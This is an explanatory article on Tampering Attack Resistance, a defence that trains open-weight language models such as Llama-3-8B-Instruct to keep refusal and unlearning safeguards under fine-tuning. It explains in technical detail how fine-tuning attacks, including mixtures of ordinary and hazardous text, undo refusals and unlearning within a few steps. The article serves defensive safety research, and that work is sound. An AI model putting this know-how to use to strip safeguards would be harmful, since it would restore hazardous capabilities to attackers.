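# Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR): training open-weight language models to keep their safeguards under fine-tuning

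## Open model weights and the aim of a safeguard that survives fine-tuning

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is a method for training a language model so that people who download it cannot easily remove its safeguards by training it further. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's 2024 chat model with 8 billion parameters. They applied it to safeguards that withhold expert knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks and, in a separate experiment, to a safeguard that makes the model refuse harmful requests. They corrected some of their original claims before the paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025.

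A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Publishing weights has real benefits. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, a talk on TAR by one of its creators, Mazeika (2024) pointed out that much academic work on making language models robust to hostile prompts would probably not have happened without Meta's open Llama models.

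*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the control that developers give up when they release a model's weights. Developers of closed models put filters around the model to catch dangerous questions and answers, but anyone running a downloaded copy can switch such filters off. Nobody can monitor use centrally or ban an abusive customer. Release is also irreversible. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version, but it has no way to recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Any protection for an open-weight model must therefore be in the weights themselves, which an attacker can edit.

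### What fine-tuning does

People usually edit a model's weights by supervised fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on a chosen set of example texts. A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Fine-tuning lowers this loss on the example texts.

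It does so in steps. At each step the software draws a small batch of examples, computes the loss, and computes the gradient g, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weights θ the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η · g

The learning rate η sets the size of each update. If it is too small, the model barely changes, and if it is too large, the update can wreck the model's existing abilities. In practice, an optimiser such as AdamW replaces the bare gradient with a running average of recent gradients and scales the update separately for each weight. The amount of data processed depends on both the number of steps and the batch size. For example, 500 steps with 32 examples per batch process 16,000 examples. Each combination of these settings is in effect a different attack, and a safeguard that withstands one may fail against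 another.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning updates far fewer numbers. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 8 the two thin matrices have 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. After training, the user can add BA into W₀ and get an ordinary weight file. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, low-rank adaptation cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Lower memory use helps attackers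 as much as honest users, so a safeguard for open weights has to hold against both full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation.

### Why the usual safeguards fail

By 2024, developers had two main ways to build protection into weights. Refusal training uses example answers or human preference ratings to teach a model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning tries to remove the hazardous knowledge, so that even someone who gets the model to answer learns nothing useful.

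Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on at most 100 examples largely removed models' refusals, and that even harmless training data weakened them. Llama-2's refusals held up quite well against hostile prompts, but Mazeika recalls that people had fine-tuned them away within a week of the model's release.

Unlearning does not appear to withstand fine-tuning any better, though in theory it looks sturdier. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed an unlearning method called RMU, which alters a model's internal activations on hazardous text. They meant it mainly for closed models and acknowledged that it does not stop people from retraining the knowledge into an open one. Tamirisa and colleagues later measured this. RMU lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice biosecurity questions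 from 70.5% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to an average of 64.9%. With LLMU, another unlearning method, attackers needed fewer than 20 steps to reduce their loss to the level at which hazardous knowledge returns. Although these tests come from researchers presenting a competing method, few dispute the result. Casper and colleagues, surveying the field two years later, write that fine-tuning consistently undoes standard safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps.

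The likely reason is that both methods optimise the model only at the weights the developer releases. Their training objectives ignore the nearby weights that a few steps of fine-tuning will reach. A model that refuses every harmful request at release can therefore become fully compliant after a small change to its weights.

### The threat model and the definition

A threat model states who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. In the threat model that Tamirisa and colleagues adopt, the defender builds a safeguard into the model and releases the weights, and cannot respond after that. The attacker then has unrestricted access to the weights and can change them in any way, within a limited computing budget. A change meant to remove a safeguard is a tampering attack.

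The TAR paper gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable budget. It rules out attackers who would use a significant fraction of the computing power that went into training the model, since they could train their own model without safeguards. This argument is sound, but it excludes only the top end of the very wide range of budgets between 500 steps and a pre-training run.

Two other limits affect how to read the results. The TAR experiments test only fine-tuning attacks, although people can also tamper with a model by, for example, pruning its weights or merging it with another model. The study also leaves out jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering. Jailbreaks don't change the weights, but someone who has downloaded a model can use them too. Tamper resistance is thus only one property that a safe open-weight model would need, and a model could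 have it and still be easy to trick with prompts.

The definition follows from this set-up. Write θ for the released weights, attack for a procedure within the attacker's budget, and θ′ = attack(θ) for the weights that come out of it. Let safety_metric be some score that is high when the safeguard works. Then a safeguard is tamper-resistant if

safety_metric(θ′) is high across a broad range of strong attacks.

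There is no threshold for "high" here and no fixed list of attacks, so tamper resistance is a matter of degree, and a claim of it is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this and suggest measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks a safeguard withstands; they ran up to 26. This measure is still in tension with the threat model, because a real attacker can try many configurations and keep whichever works best. If two or three of the 26 attacks succeed, a good average across all of them overstates the protection.

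The definition needs a second condition, because a useless model could satisfy the first. If the defender overwrote all the weights with random noise, the model would answer hazardous questions no better than chance, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning would not turn it into a working language model. Its safety score would therefore stay high after every attack. To rule this out, Tamirisa and colleagues require that the released model also do well on a capabilities_metric, a score for ordinary usefulness, and they judge a safeguard on both scores together. This requirement applies only to the released weights θ, so an attack that leaves the model both harmless and broken does not count against the defender.

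### The four measures

To turn this into numbers they use four existing benchmarks, a safety score and a capability score for each type of safeguard.

For hazardous knowledge, the safety score comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues published. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on the questions from the restricted field is called the forget accuracy, and the defender wants it low. Without a safeguard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 70.5% in biosecurity, 47.8% in chemistry and 46.4% in cybersecurity, so accuracy can fall about twice as far in biosecurity before it reaches the level of guessing. The chemistry set is small enough that a model guessing at random will typically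 score about 2 points above or below 25%.

The matching capability score comes from MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Tamirisa and colleagues leave out the subjects close to the restricted field and call accuracy on the rest "retain accuracy". The undefended model's retain accuracy is 67% to 68%.

Refusals need different measures, since a model that can answer a harmful question still behaves well if it declines. The safety score comes from HarmBench, a framework for automated testing with jailbreak prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues run a fixed set of its test cases on the model after a tampering attack and record the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts with which the model complies. They use jailbreak prompts for this test even though their threat model excludes jailbreaking attacks. The capability score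 comes from MT-Bench, in which another language model grades answers to multi-turn questions; Llama-3-8B-Instruct starts at 8.1.

The case for TAR depends mostly on WMDP, a benchmark that measures dangerous knowledge indirectly because publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers. Li and colleagues had experts write questions about knowledge that leads to, is close to or forms part of the dangerous material, and other experts removed anything that looked too sensitive. The hope is that a model without this expert knowledge will also lack the hazardous knowledge.

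There was one direct check of whether the public score reflects similar hazardous knowledge beyond the published questions. Reviewers had withheld 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that it does, but only for biosecurity. The withheld questions are also multiple-choice, so they don't test whether the score tracks what a person could do with the model's help.

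Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The first claim seems reasonable for a model that never learned the material. It is less certain for a model trained to score low, which may still hold knowledge that the questions do not bring out. RMU's jump from 31.2% to 64.9% is consistent with this, although some of the gain could be new learning from the attacker's data. The score also measures only what the model can answer unaided. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model ignorant of biological threats still answered questions about them effectively when given a text containing the answer. A forget accuracy near 25% after an attack is therefore good evidence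 that the attack failed to restore expert-level answers, but much weaker evidence that the model is safe in the hands of a determined person.

### Who made TAR

Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi and Mantas Mazeika, who had all worked on WMDP, led the work, with colleagues at the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit), the University of Illinois and several other institutions. In TAR's first stage, the defender installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not survive fine-tuning. In the second, inspired by an earlier method called MLAC, the defender repeatedly simulates short fine-tuning attacks on the model and adjusts the weights they start from, so that the attacks achieve as little as possible while the model keeps its general abilities.

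## The first stage: installing an ordinary safeguard

TAR's training against simulated attacks starts from a model that already withholds the restricted knowledge. For biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues installed this safeguard with their own method, Random Mapping, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text.

### How Random Mapping works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and its values after a given layer are the token's activations at that layer. The vector initially represents only the token itself, but the layers add information from the words before it, so the activations for "culture" differ between a passage about bacteria and one about opera.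 The model predicts the next token from the vector after the last layer.

Random Mapping trains the model to produce noise in place of these activations when the text is hazardous. A training step works like this:

1. The defender runs the model on a hazardous passage and records the activations of every token after every layer.
2. For each token, a hash function (a fixed rule that turns an input into a number) selects a random vector whose entries come from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. The same token always gets the same vector.
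3. The defender measures how closely the token's activations line up with its random vector.
4. The defender also runs the model on ordinary text and computes the usual cross-entropy loss.
5. An update to the weights brings the activations on hazardous text closer to their random vectors while keeping the loss on ordinary text low.

The paper's Equation 3 puts this into one objective:

min over θ of E_{x∼D_TR} [ 1 − | h_θ(x) · rand_hashed(x) / (‖h_θ(x)‖ ‖rand_hashed(x)‖) | ] + L_LM(θ; D_retain)

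Here θ is the model's weights, and E_{x∼D_TR} is an average over passages x from the hazardous dataset D_TR. The activations on a passage are h_θ(x), and the random vectors for its tokens are rand_hashed(x). The symbol · between two vectors is the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and sums the results, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. L_LM is the cross-entropy loss on D_retain, the text on which the model should stay competent.

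The fraction inside the bars is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a token's activations had only two entries, (3, 4), and its random vector were (4, 3). The dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the bracket is 0.04. If the random vector were (4, −3), the dot product would be 0 and the bracket would be 1. With 4,096 entries, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any vector chosen independently of it, so the absolute value of the cosine is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The bracket therefore starts close to 1, and training pushes it towards 0.

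Because of the absolute value, the bracket is also small when the activations point directly away from the random vector. With a target of (−4, −3) in the example, the cosine is −0.96 and the bracket is again 0.04. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the objective as maximising cosine similarity, which isn't quite accurate. The difference probably does no harm, because the opposite of a random direction is just as meaningless as the direction itself, and the activations can move towards whichever is nearer.

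This should hurt the model's answers because the target depends only on the token. If a model met the objective perfectly, the activations for "culture" would lie along the same line in every hazardous passage and would lose almost everything the model had worked out from the surrounding words. Different tokens also have nearly perpendicular targets, so the model can't meet the objective by sending all hazardous text in one direction.

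The vectors have to stay fixed during training, and an experiment with RAd, a related unlearning method, suggests why. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that RAd lowered the WMDP accuracy of Zephyr-7B from 54.4% to 26.5% with a single fixed random vector, but failed to unlearn when a new vector was drawn at every step. The paper attributes the failure to successive updates pulling the activations in conflicting directions and undoing one another. Hashing avoids this problem because a token has the same target every time it appears.

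The second part of the equation confines the damage to hazardous text. Without it, the model could lower the bracketed term by turning all text into noise, harmless passages included. The choice of the two datasets therefore matters a great deal. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues took biology-related passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and had another language model label each one as cellular biology or not. This gave 7,558 passages to scramble and 42,426 to preserve. They mixed the preserved passages with general examples of instructions and answers. For chemistry they used a private dataset of hazardous text, and for cybersecurity they used slightly over 18,000 write-ups of solutions to hacking competitions.

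Much of the "hazardous" biology text is therefore ordinary science. Li and colleagues had assembled a set of texts for unlearning WMDP's biosecurity material, but the researchers kept it out of training and saved it for test attacks. For Random Mapping to work, the scrambling has to spread from cell biology to the topics of the WMDP questions, which would probably also damage the model's knowledge of harmless biology.

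### How it differs from RMU

RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues, also replaces activations on hazardous text with random ones, but only in one intermediate layer and with the same target for every token. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives this target as c·u, where u is a random vector of length 1 and c is a number the defender chooses. RMU thus fixes both the direction and the length of the activations, whereas the cosine in Random Mapping depends only on direction.

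Because of this difference, Random Mapping needs neither a choice of layer nor a value for c, which is awkward to tune. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) found that RMU works less well in a model's middle and later layers, and they got it to work in most layers by scaling c to the length of the original activations. They also argued mathematically that steering activations towards a random target makes the model less confident in its next token, so that it produces wrong or nonsensical answers. Their analysis concerns RMU, but the same thing probably happens under Random Mapping.

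### What the stage achieves alone

To find out what each part of TAR contributes, Tamirisa and colleagues ran ablations for biosecurity, in which they left out one part and tested the resulting model. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the final version of the paper and the last column comes from the September 2024 version.

| Model | Retain accuracy before attack | Forget accuracy before attack | Average forget accuracy after attack | After attack, September 2024 version |
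|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 59.4% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 46.9% |
| Full TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 31.3% |

Before an attack, Random Mapping lowers forget accuracy from 70.5% to 27.3%, about 2 points above guessing. Fine-tuning then raises it to 61.6% on average, undoing almost four-fifths of the reduction. Random Mapping is therefore about as weak a safeguard for open weights as the older unlearning methods.

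Random Mapping also lowers retain accuracy by 7.6 points, from 67.3% to 59.7%. This score excludes subjects close to biosecurity, so the loss is in fields the defender did not want to affect. RMU leaves forget accuracy about 4 points higher but lowers retain accuracy by only 1.5 points. RMU may preserve more retain accuracy because it penalises any change to the activations on ordinary text, while Equation 3 only requires the model to keep predicting such text well. Random Mapping also disturbs every layer, which may contribute to its larger loss.

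### What TAR loses without it

One ablation skips Random Mapping and trains the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly against simulated attacks. After test attacks, this model has an average forget accuracy of 35.5%, compared with 35.2% for full TAR. The difference is well within the sampling error, which is about 1.3 points for a score near 35% on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. In the final version, the durability of the biosecurity safeguard therefore comes almost entirely from the training against simulated attacks.

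The September 2024 version had led to the opposite conclusion. It reported 46.9% without Random Mapping and 31.3% with it, and Tamirisa and colleagues credited the initial safeguard with 15.6 points of durability. The corrections nearly closed this gap by lowering the figure without Random Mapping by 11.4 points and raising the figure for full TAR by 3.9. The researchers had called the stage important for strong tamper resistance, but in the final version they call it crucial for safety before an attack.

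The scores before an attack support the new description. Without Random Mapping, the released model answers 47.3% of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with 28.1% for full TAR. The training against simulated attacks scores the model only after an attack has changed its weights, so it does not directly lower accuracy at the weights the defender releases. Forget accuracy at those weights still drops from 70.5% to 47.3%, presumably because the attacked weights are close to them, but it stays well above chance.

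Fine-tuning the ablated model on hazardous text lowers its score on hazardous questions from 47.3% to an average of 35.5%. A sensible attacker would test the model first, notice this and use it as downloaded, so the fairest figure for the ablated model is 47.3%. For full TAR, where the average attack does help the attacker, the corresponding figure is the post-attack score of 35.2%. The two models score almost the same after an attack, so Random Mapping adds nothing measurable to durability. It does, however, lower the score by about 12 points when the attacker can choose not to fine-tune. The post-attack scores are averages over many attacks, and an attacker who found an unusually good one would do better against either model.

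Those 12 points come with a loss of general ability. Relative to the unprotected model, Random Mapping alone lowers retain accuracy by 7.6 points, and training against simulated attacks alone lowers it by 4.8. These losses add up to 12.4 points, close to the 12.6 that full TAR loses. This suggests that most of TAR's damage to the model's wider knowledge comes from Random Mapping, which does not make the safeguard durable.

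It is unclear whether a gentler initial safeguard would work as well. Replacing Random Mapping with RMU might raise retain accuracy by several points, but it might also raise forget accuracy before an attack by a few points. This estimate assumes that the accuracy losses from the two stages add together, which may not hold for another method. The ablations remove Random Mapping but don't test a replacement. Tamirisa and colleagues say that the initial safeguard can come from a wide variety of existing methods, so TAR's design allows such a test.

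### The refusal setting

For the experiment on refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to decline harmful requests. That training served as the initial safeguard in place of Random Mapping. A defender starting from a model without refusals could add them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer, or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers did not repeat the ablation with a model that lacked refusal training, so it is unknown how much the initial safeguard contributes to TAR's refusal results.

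## The second stage: training against simulated attacks

Random Mapping suppresses hazardous knowledge only until someone fine-tunes the model. In TAR's second stage, the defender searches for nearby weights that are a poor starting point for fine-tuning on hazardous text. The technique comes from meta-learning, in which researchers train a model for how well it will learn later.

### Meta-learning and its reversal

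Ordinary training lowers a model's loss at its current weights. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed lowering the loss that the model will have after some fine-tuning on a new task. For a single step of fine-tuning, their method, MAML, solves this problem:

min over θ of Σᵢ Lᵢ( θ − α · ∇Lᵢ(θ) )

Here Lᵢ is the loss on task i, ∇Lᵢ(θ) is its gradient, and α is the learning rate of the fine-tuning. The expression in the outer brackets gives the weights after one step on task i. The inner loop of training fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of fine-tuning ends with a lower loss, which makes the model easy to fine-tune.

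Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, reversed the goal. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), searches for starting weights from which fine-tuning on a harmful task ends with a high loss, while the model still performs well on a desired task. They tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies in which they had replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". They wanted the model to recognise a person's profession but be hard to adapt to recognising gender.

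After 50,000 steps of MLAC, attackers who fine-tuned the model to predict gender did about as well as attackers who started from random weights, even though each attacker could try 50 combinations of settings. Henderson and colleagues also tested a simpler defence that removes gender information from the model's activations without simulating fine-tuning, but it had no visible effect on the attackers. This is good evidence that simulating the attack matters, although two-way classification by a tiny model is very different from expert biology in an 8-billion-parameter chat model.

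TAR applies the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The inner loop simulates attacks, and the outer loop updates the weights that these attacks start from.

### The objective

Equation 1 of the TAR paper states what the defender wants:

min over θ of λ_TR · E_{attack∼A_train} [ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

A_train is the set of simulated attacks, attack(θ) is again the attacked weights, and E is the average over attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model still behaves as the defender wishes on D_TR, a set of hazardous text. For hazardous knowledge, this means the attacked model is highly uncertain about the next token. For refusals, it means the model still prefers refusing to complying. L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the model still handles ordinary text well. λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each loss counts.

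The defender computes the tamper-resistance loss on the weights after a simulated attack, and the retain loss on the unattacked weights, which are the ones users will download. As in the definition of tamper resistance, the model doesn't have to stay useful after an attack.

### Algorithm 1, line by line

The paper's Algorithm 1 turns this objective into a procedure:

1. Install the initial safeguard in the original model θ. Call the result θ₀.
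2. Begin an outer step i, starting from the current weights θᵢ₋₁. Set a running total, g_TR, to zero.
3. Draw a batch x_TR of hazardous text from D_TR.
4. Draw an attack from A_train, run it on θᵢ₋₁ and compute the tamper-resistance loss of the attacked model on x_TR. Add the gradient of this loss, divided by the number of attacks, to g_TR.
5. Repeat line 4 until g_TR holds the average gradient over all the attacks for this outer step.
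6. Draw a batch x_r of ordinary text from D_retain. Compute the gradient of the retain loss on it at θᵢ₋₁, and call this g_retain.
7. Update the weights: θᵢ ← θᵢ₋₁ − η · (λ_TR · g_TR + λ_retain · g_retain).
8. Go back to line 2 and repeat for N outer steps. Release θ_N.

The defender uses the attacked weights only to compute a gradient, then discards them and applies the update in line 7 to the weights from before the attack. The next outer step attacks the updated model, so each simulated attack targets the latest version of the defence.

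### The retain loss

Equation 2 defines the retain loss:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E_{x∼D_retain} [ L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_{θ_G0}(x)‖² ]

L_LM is the usual cross-entropy loss on ordinary text. The other term is the squared distance between the activations of the model in training, h_θ(x), and those of a frozen copy saved after the first stage, h_{θ_G0}(x), on the same text. If a token's activations had only two entries and moved from (3, 4) to (3, 6), this term would be 4. Random Mapping also uses L_LM but has no such distance term.

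Algorithm 1 and Equation 2 use different frozen models as the reference for this comparison. The algorithm compares the activations with h_θ, where θ is the original model before any safeguard, while the equation compares them with the safeguarded model, θ_G0. Tamirisa and colleagues kept the mismatch in the published conference paper, and their text does not resolve it because they call both models "the base model".

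The choice of reference model could affect the model's usefulness, because Random Mapping also disturbs the activations on ordinary text. If the reference is the original model, the retain loss pulls those activations back toward their original values and might repair some of the damage. With the safeguarded model as the reference, the penalty starts at zero and tends to preserve the damage.

The ablation results fit the equation slightly better. Training against simulated attacks lowers retain accuracy by about 5 points with or without Random Mapping. If the retain loss were repairing damage from the first stage, the drop should be smaller after Random Mapping. This is weak evidence because the penalty might be too small to repair much in either case.

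### The first-order approximation

Line 4 of the algorithm is difficult to compute because the defender can change only the starting weights θ, while the tamper-resistance loss depends on the attacked weights θ′ = attack(θ). To find the right update, the defender has to know how a small change in θ would affect θ′ after a whole fine-tuning run.

By the chain rule, the exact gradient is the gradient at the attacked weights multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian, which holds the effect of every starting weight on every attacked weight. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, write this matrix as a product with one factor for each fine-tuning step. For an attack of T plain gradient steps with learning rate α, the exact gradient is

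(I − αH₁) · (I − αH₂) · … · (I − αH_T) · ∇L_TR(θ′)

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. H_t is the Hessian at step t. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss and describes the curvature of that loss in every direction.

For a model with 8 billion weights, each of these matrices would have about 6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Software can avoid building them by working backwards through the attack one step at a time, but it then needs the weights from every step. At 2 bytes per weight, one copy of the model takes 16 gigabytes and 64 copies take 1,024 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes on the eight graphics processors that Tamirisa and colleagues used. Recomputing the copies instead of storing them would save memory but take more time.

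TAR therefore uses the first-order version of MAML, which replaces the entire product with the identity matrix and leaves only ∇L_TR(θ′). The defender computes this gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as if shifting the starting weights would shift the attacked weights by the same amount.

Tamirisa and colleagues also call this a straight-through estimator. The name comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013), which credits the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton proposed it for neurons that output only 0 or 1 and so have no useful derivative. The method sends the gradient back through such a neuron as though the neuron had copied its input. The 2013 paper calls the resulting gradient clearly biased. Its sign is correct for a single layer of neurons but isn't guaranteed to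 be correct for several layers.

### A one-parameter example

A model with one weight shows how large the error can be. Let the attacker's loss be (θ − a)²/2, where a is the value the attacker wants. The gradient is θ − a. With a step size of 0.1, each step of the attack removes a tenth of the remaining distance to a:

θ_new − a = 0.9 · (θ − a)

After 64 steps, the attack's distance from a is about 0.0012 (0.9⁶⁴) times its starting distance.

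The same factor appears in the exact gradient. The second derivative of the attacker's loss is 1 everywhere, so each of the 64 factors is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the exact gradient is 0.9^64 ≈ 0.0012 times the gradient at the attacked weight. The first-order approximation replaces 0.0012 with 1, so it overstates the defender's influence on the end of the attack by a factor of about 850.

Suppose the defender wants to maximize the attacker's final loss. Following either gradient moves the start further from a, so the approximation gets the direction right. With an outer learning rate of 1, the first-order update moves the start from a distance of 1 to 1.0012. The attack then ends only about 0.0000014 further from a than before.

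More outer steps would delay the attacker but would not stop one who keeps going. For the attack to end at distance 1, it would have to start about 850 away, and another 64 steps would bring the attacker back to 0.0012. Starting ten times further away adds only about 22 steps to the attack. The loss is convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl, so every starting point leads down to the same minimum. A defender who also has to keep the model useful could not move the starting point very far anyway.

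A starting point can resist a long attack only if the attacker's loss has a different shape. Suppose the loss is a bowl near the point a but flat further out. The gradient is zero on the flat part, so an attack that starts there never moves, however many steps it takes. The second derivative is also zero there, so every factor in the product is 1 and the first-order approximation is exact. Henderson and colleagues similarly hoped to find weights from which training on the harmful task leads into a poor local minimum or a saddle point that is hard to leave, while the desired task remains easy to learn.

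The losses of large neural networks are not convex, so such places may exist. The example suggests that TAR's approximation becomes more accurate if the defender finds one. It is less informative about how the defender gets there. Where the loss curves downwards, the factors are greater than 1. With a second derivative of −1, each would be 1.1, and their product over 64 steps would be about 450. A tiny change in the starting point would then have a large effect on the end point, and the approximation would understate that effect.

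With billions of weights, the approximation can also get the gradient's direction wrong, because each direction in weight space has its own curvature and so its own factor. If the second derivative were 0.1 in one direction and 1 in another, the exact factors after 64 steps would be about 0.53 and 0.0012. The exact gradient would put most of the change in the flatter direction, where the starting weights still affect the final ones, while the first-order gradient treats both directions alike.

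### How much the approximation matters in practice

*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows that dropping the second derivatives adds an error to the gradient, and derives conditions under which training still converges. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes the bias of first-order MAML, which drops these derivatives, as irreducible. Averaging over more simulated attacks would therefore reduce the noise in TAR's gradient but not remove the error.

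In ordinary meta-learning, the error has often been harmless. Nichol and colleagues compared exact MAML with the first-order version on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small pictures, where a model has to tell five new classes of image apart. With one example per class, exact MAML reached 48.7% accuracy and the first-order version 48.1%. With five, they reached 63.1% and 63.2%.

Their mathematics suggests a reason. When the learning rate times the number of steps is small, both gradients have the same leading term, and the first-order version keeps half of the correction that makes fine-tuning faster. This result does not carry over directly to TAR, because the derivation assumes that the inner and outer loops use the same kind of loss, and TAR uses different ones for hazardous knowledge. The derivation also assumes that the weights move only a short distance. In the one-parameter example, the learning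 rate times the number of steps is 6.4, which is far too large for that assumption to hold. TAR's learning rates are several thousand times smaller, but it is still hard to say whether 64 steps count as short, because its attacks use AdamW, which rescales each weight's update, and the curvature of an 8-billion-parameter model's loss is unknown.

Tamirisa and colleagues don't compare their approximation with the exact gradient, which would take a lot of computation at this scale. The evidence for the approximation is that training with it lowers the loss the defender wants to reduce and produces models that withstand many test attacks. The exact gradient or a better approximation might do the same with less damage to the model, but nobody has shown this for TAR.

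### Many attacks from one run

As written, Algorithm 1 requires a separate fine-tuning run for every attack in line 4. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this took too much compute, so they treat the points along a single attack's path as the results of many attacks of increasing length. A 64-step attack, for example, passes through the weights that 4-step and 8-step attacks would have reached.

Neighbouring points are nearly the same, so the defender computes the tamper-resistance loss only at some of them, for example every fourth. A 64-step run then gives 16 attacks, of 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 64 steps. Running them separately would take 544 fine-tuning steps instead of 64. MLAC already averaged the attacker's loss over the steps of a single run in the same way.

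Including short attacks makes sense because a real attacker can stop at any point and keep the best version of the model. The drawback of the shortcut is that the 16 attacks share the same learning rate and the same examples in the same order, so they vary much less than 16 independent attacks would. Variety comes instead from drawing a new attack at each outer step.

The paper uses K for two different quantities. In Algorithm 1, K is the number of attacks drawn in each outer step, but elsewhere it is the length of the simulated attack. The two would be equal if the defender used every point on the attack's path. The defender uses every fourth point, so the 64-step simulated attack yields 16 attacks.

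The defender measures the tamper-resistance loss at all of these points on the same batch of text, x_TR. Using a fixed batch makes the gradient less noisy because none of the differences in loss between points come from changes in the text. The simulated attacker never trains on this batch, because Tamirisa and colleagues set aside 20% of the hazardous text in each field for measuring the loss and gave the attacker the other 80%.

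They took this precaution from Nichol and colleagues, who had found that first-order MAML does much worse when the final batch overlaps with earlier ones. In one test, performance began to fall at the fifth step, when the examples started to repeat. A likely reason is that the model has already fitted an example after a few steps on it, so the example's gradient provides little useful information. Using separate text also suits the defender's purpose, which is to stop an attacker from restoring knowledge beyond the passages in the fine-tuning set.

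### The simulated attacks

For each field, Tamirisa and colleagues combined three choices of data with two learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵, to get six simulated attacks.

| Field | Data for the simulated attacks |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Cell biology from the Pile; biology texts from a dataset called Camel AI; ordinary text followed by cell biology from the Pile |
| Chemistry | Hazardous chemistry; ordinary text; ordinary text followed by hazardous chemistry |
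| Cybersecurity | Hacking write-ups; ordinary text; ordinary text followed by hacking write-ups |

The attacks differ only in their data and learning rate. Each runs for 64 steps with the AdamW optimiser, uses 64 examples per batch and updates every weight. One attack therefore processes 4,096 examples.

TAR trains against attacks that begin with ordinary text because mixtures of ordinary and hazardous text broke earlier versions of it. An attacker can use the ordinary text to move the model away from its released weights before trying to teach it anything dangerous. Each run switches to hazardous text at a random step. On average, the switch comes two-thirds of the way through, around step 43, which leaves about 21 steps for the hazardous text. In chemistry and cybersecurity, the defender also trains against attacks that use only ordinary text, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken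 a safeguard.

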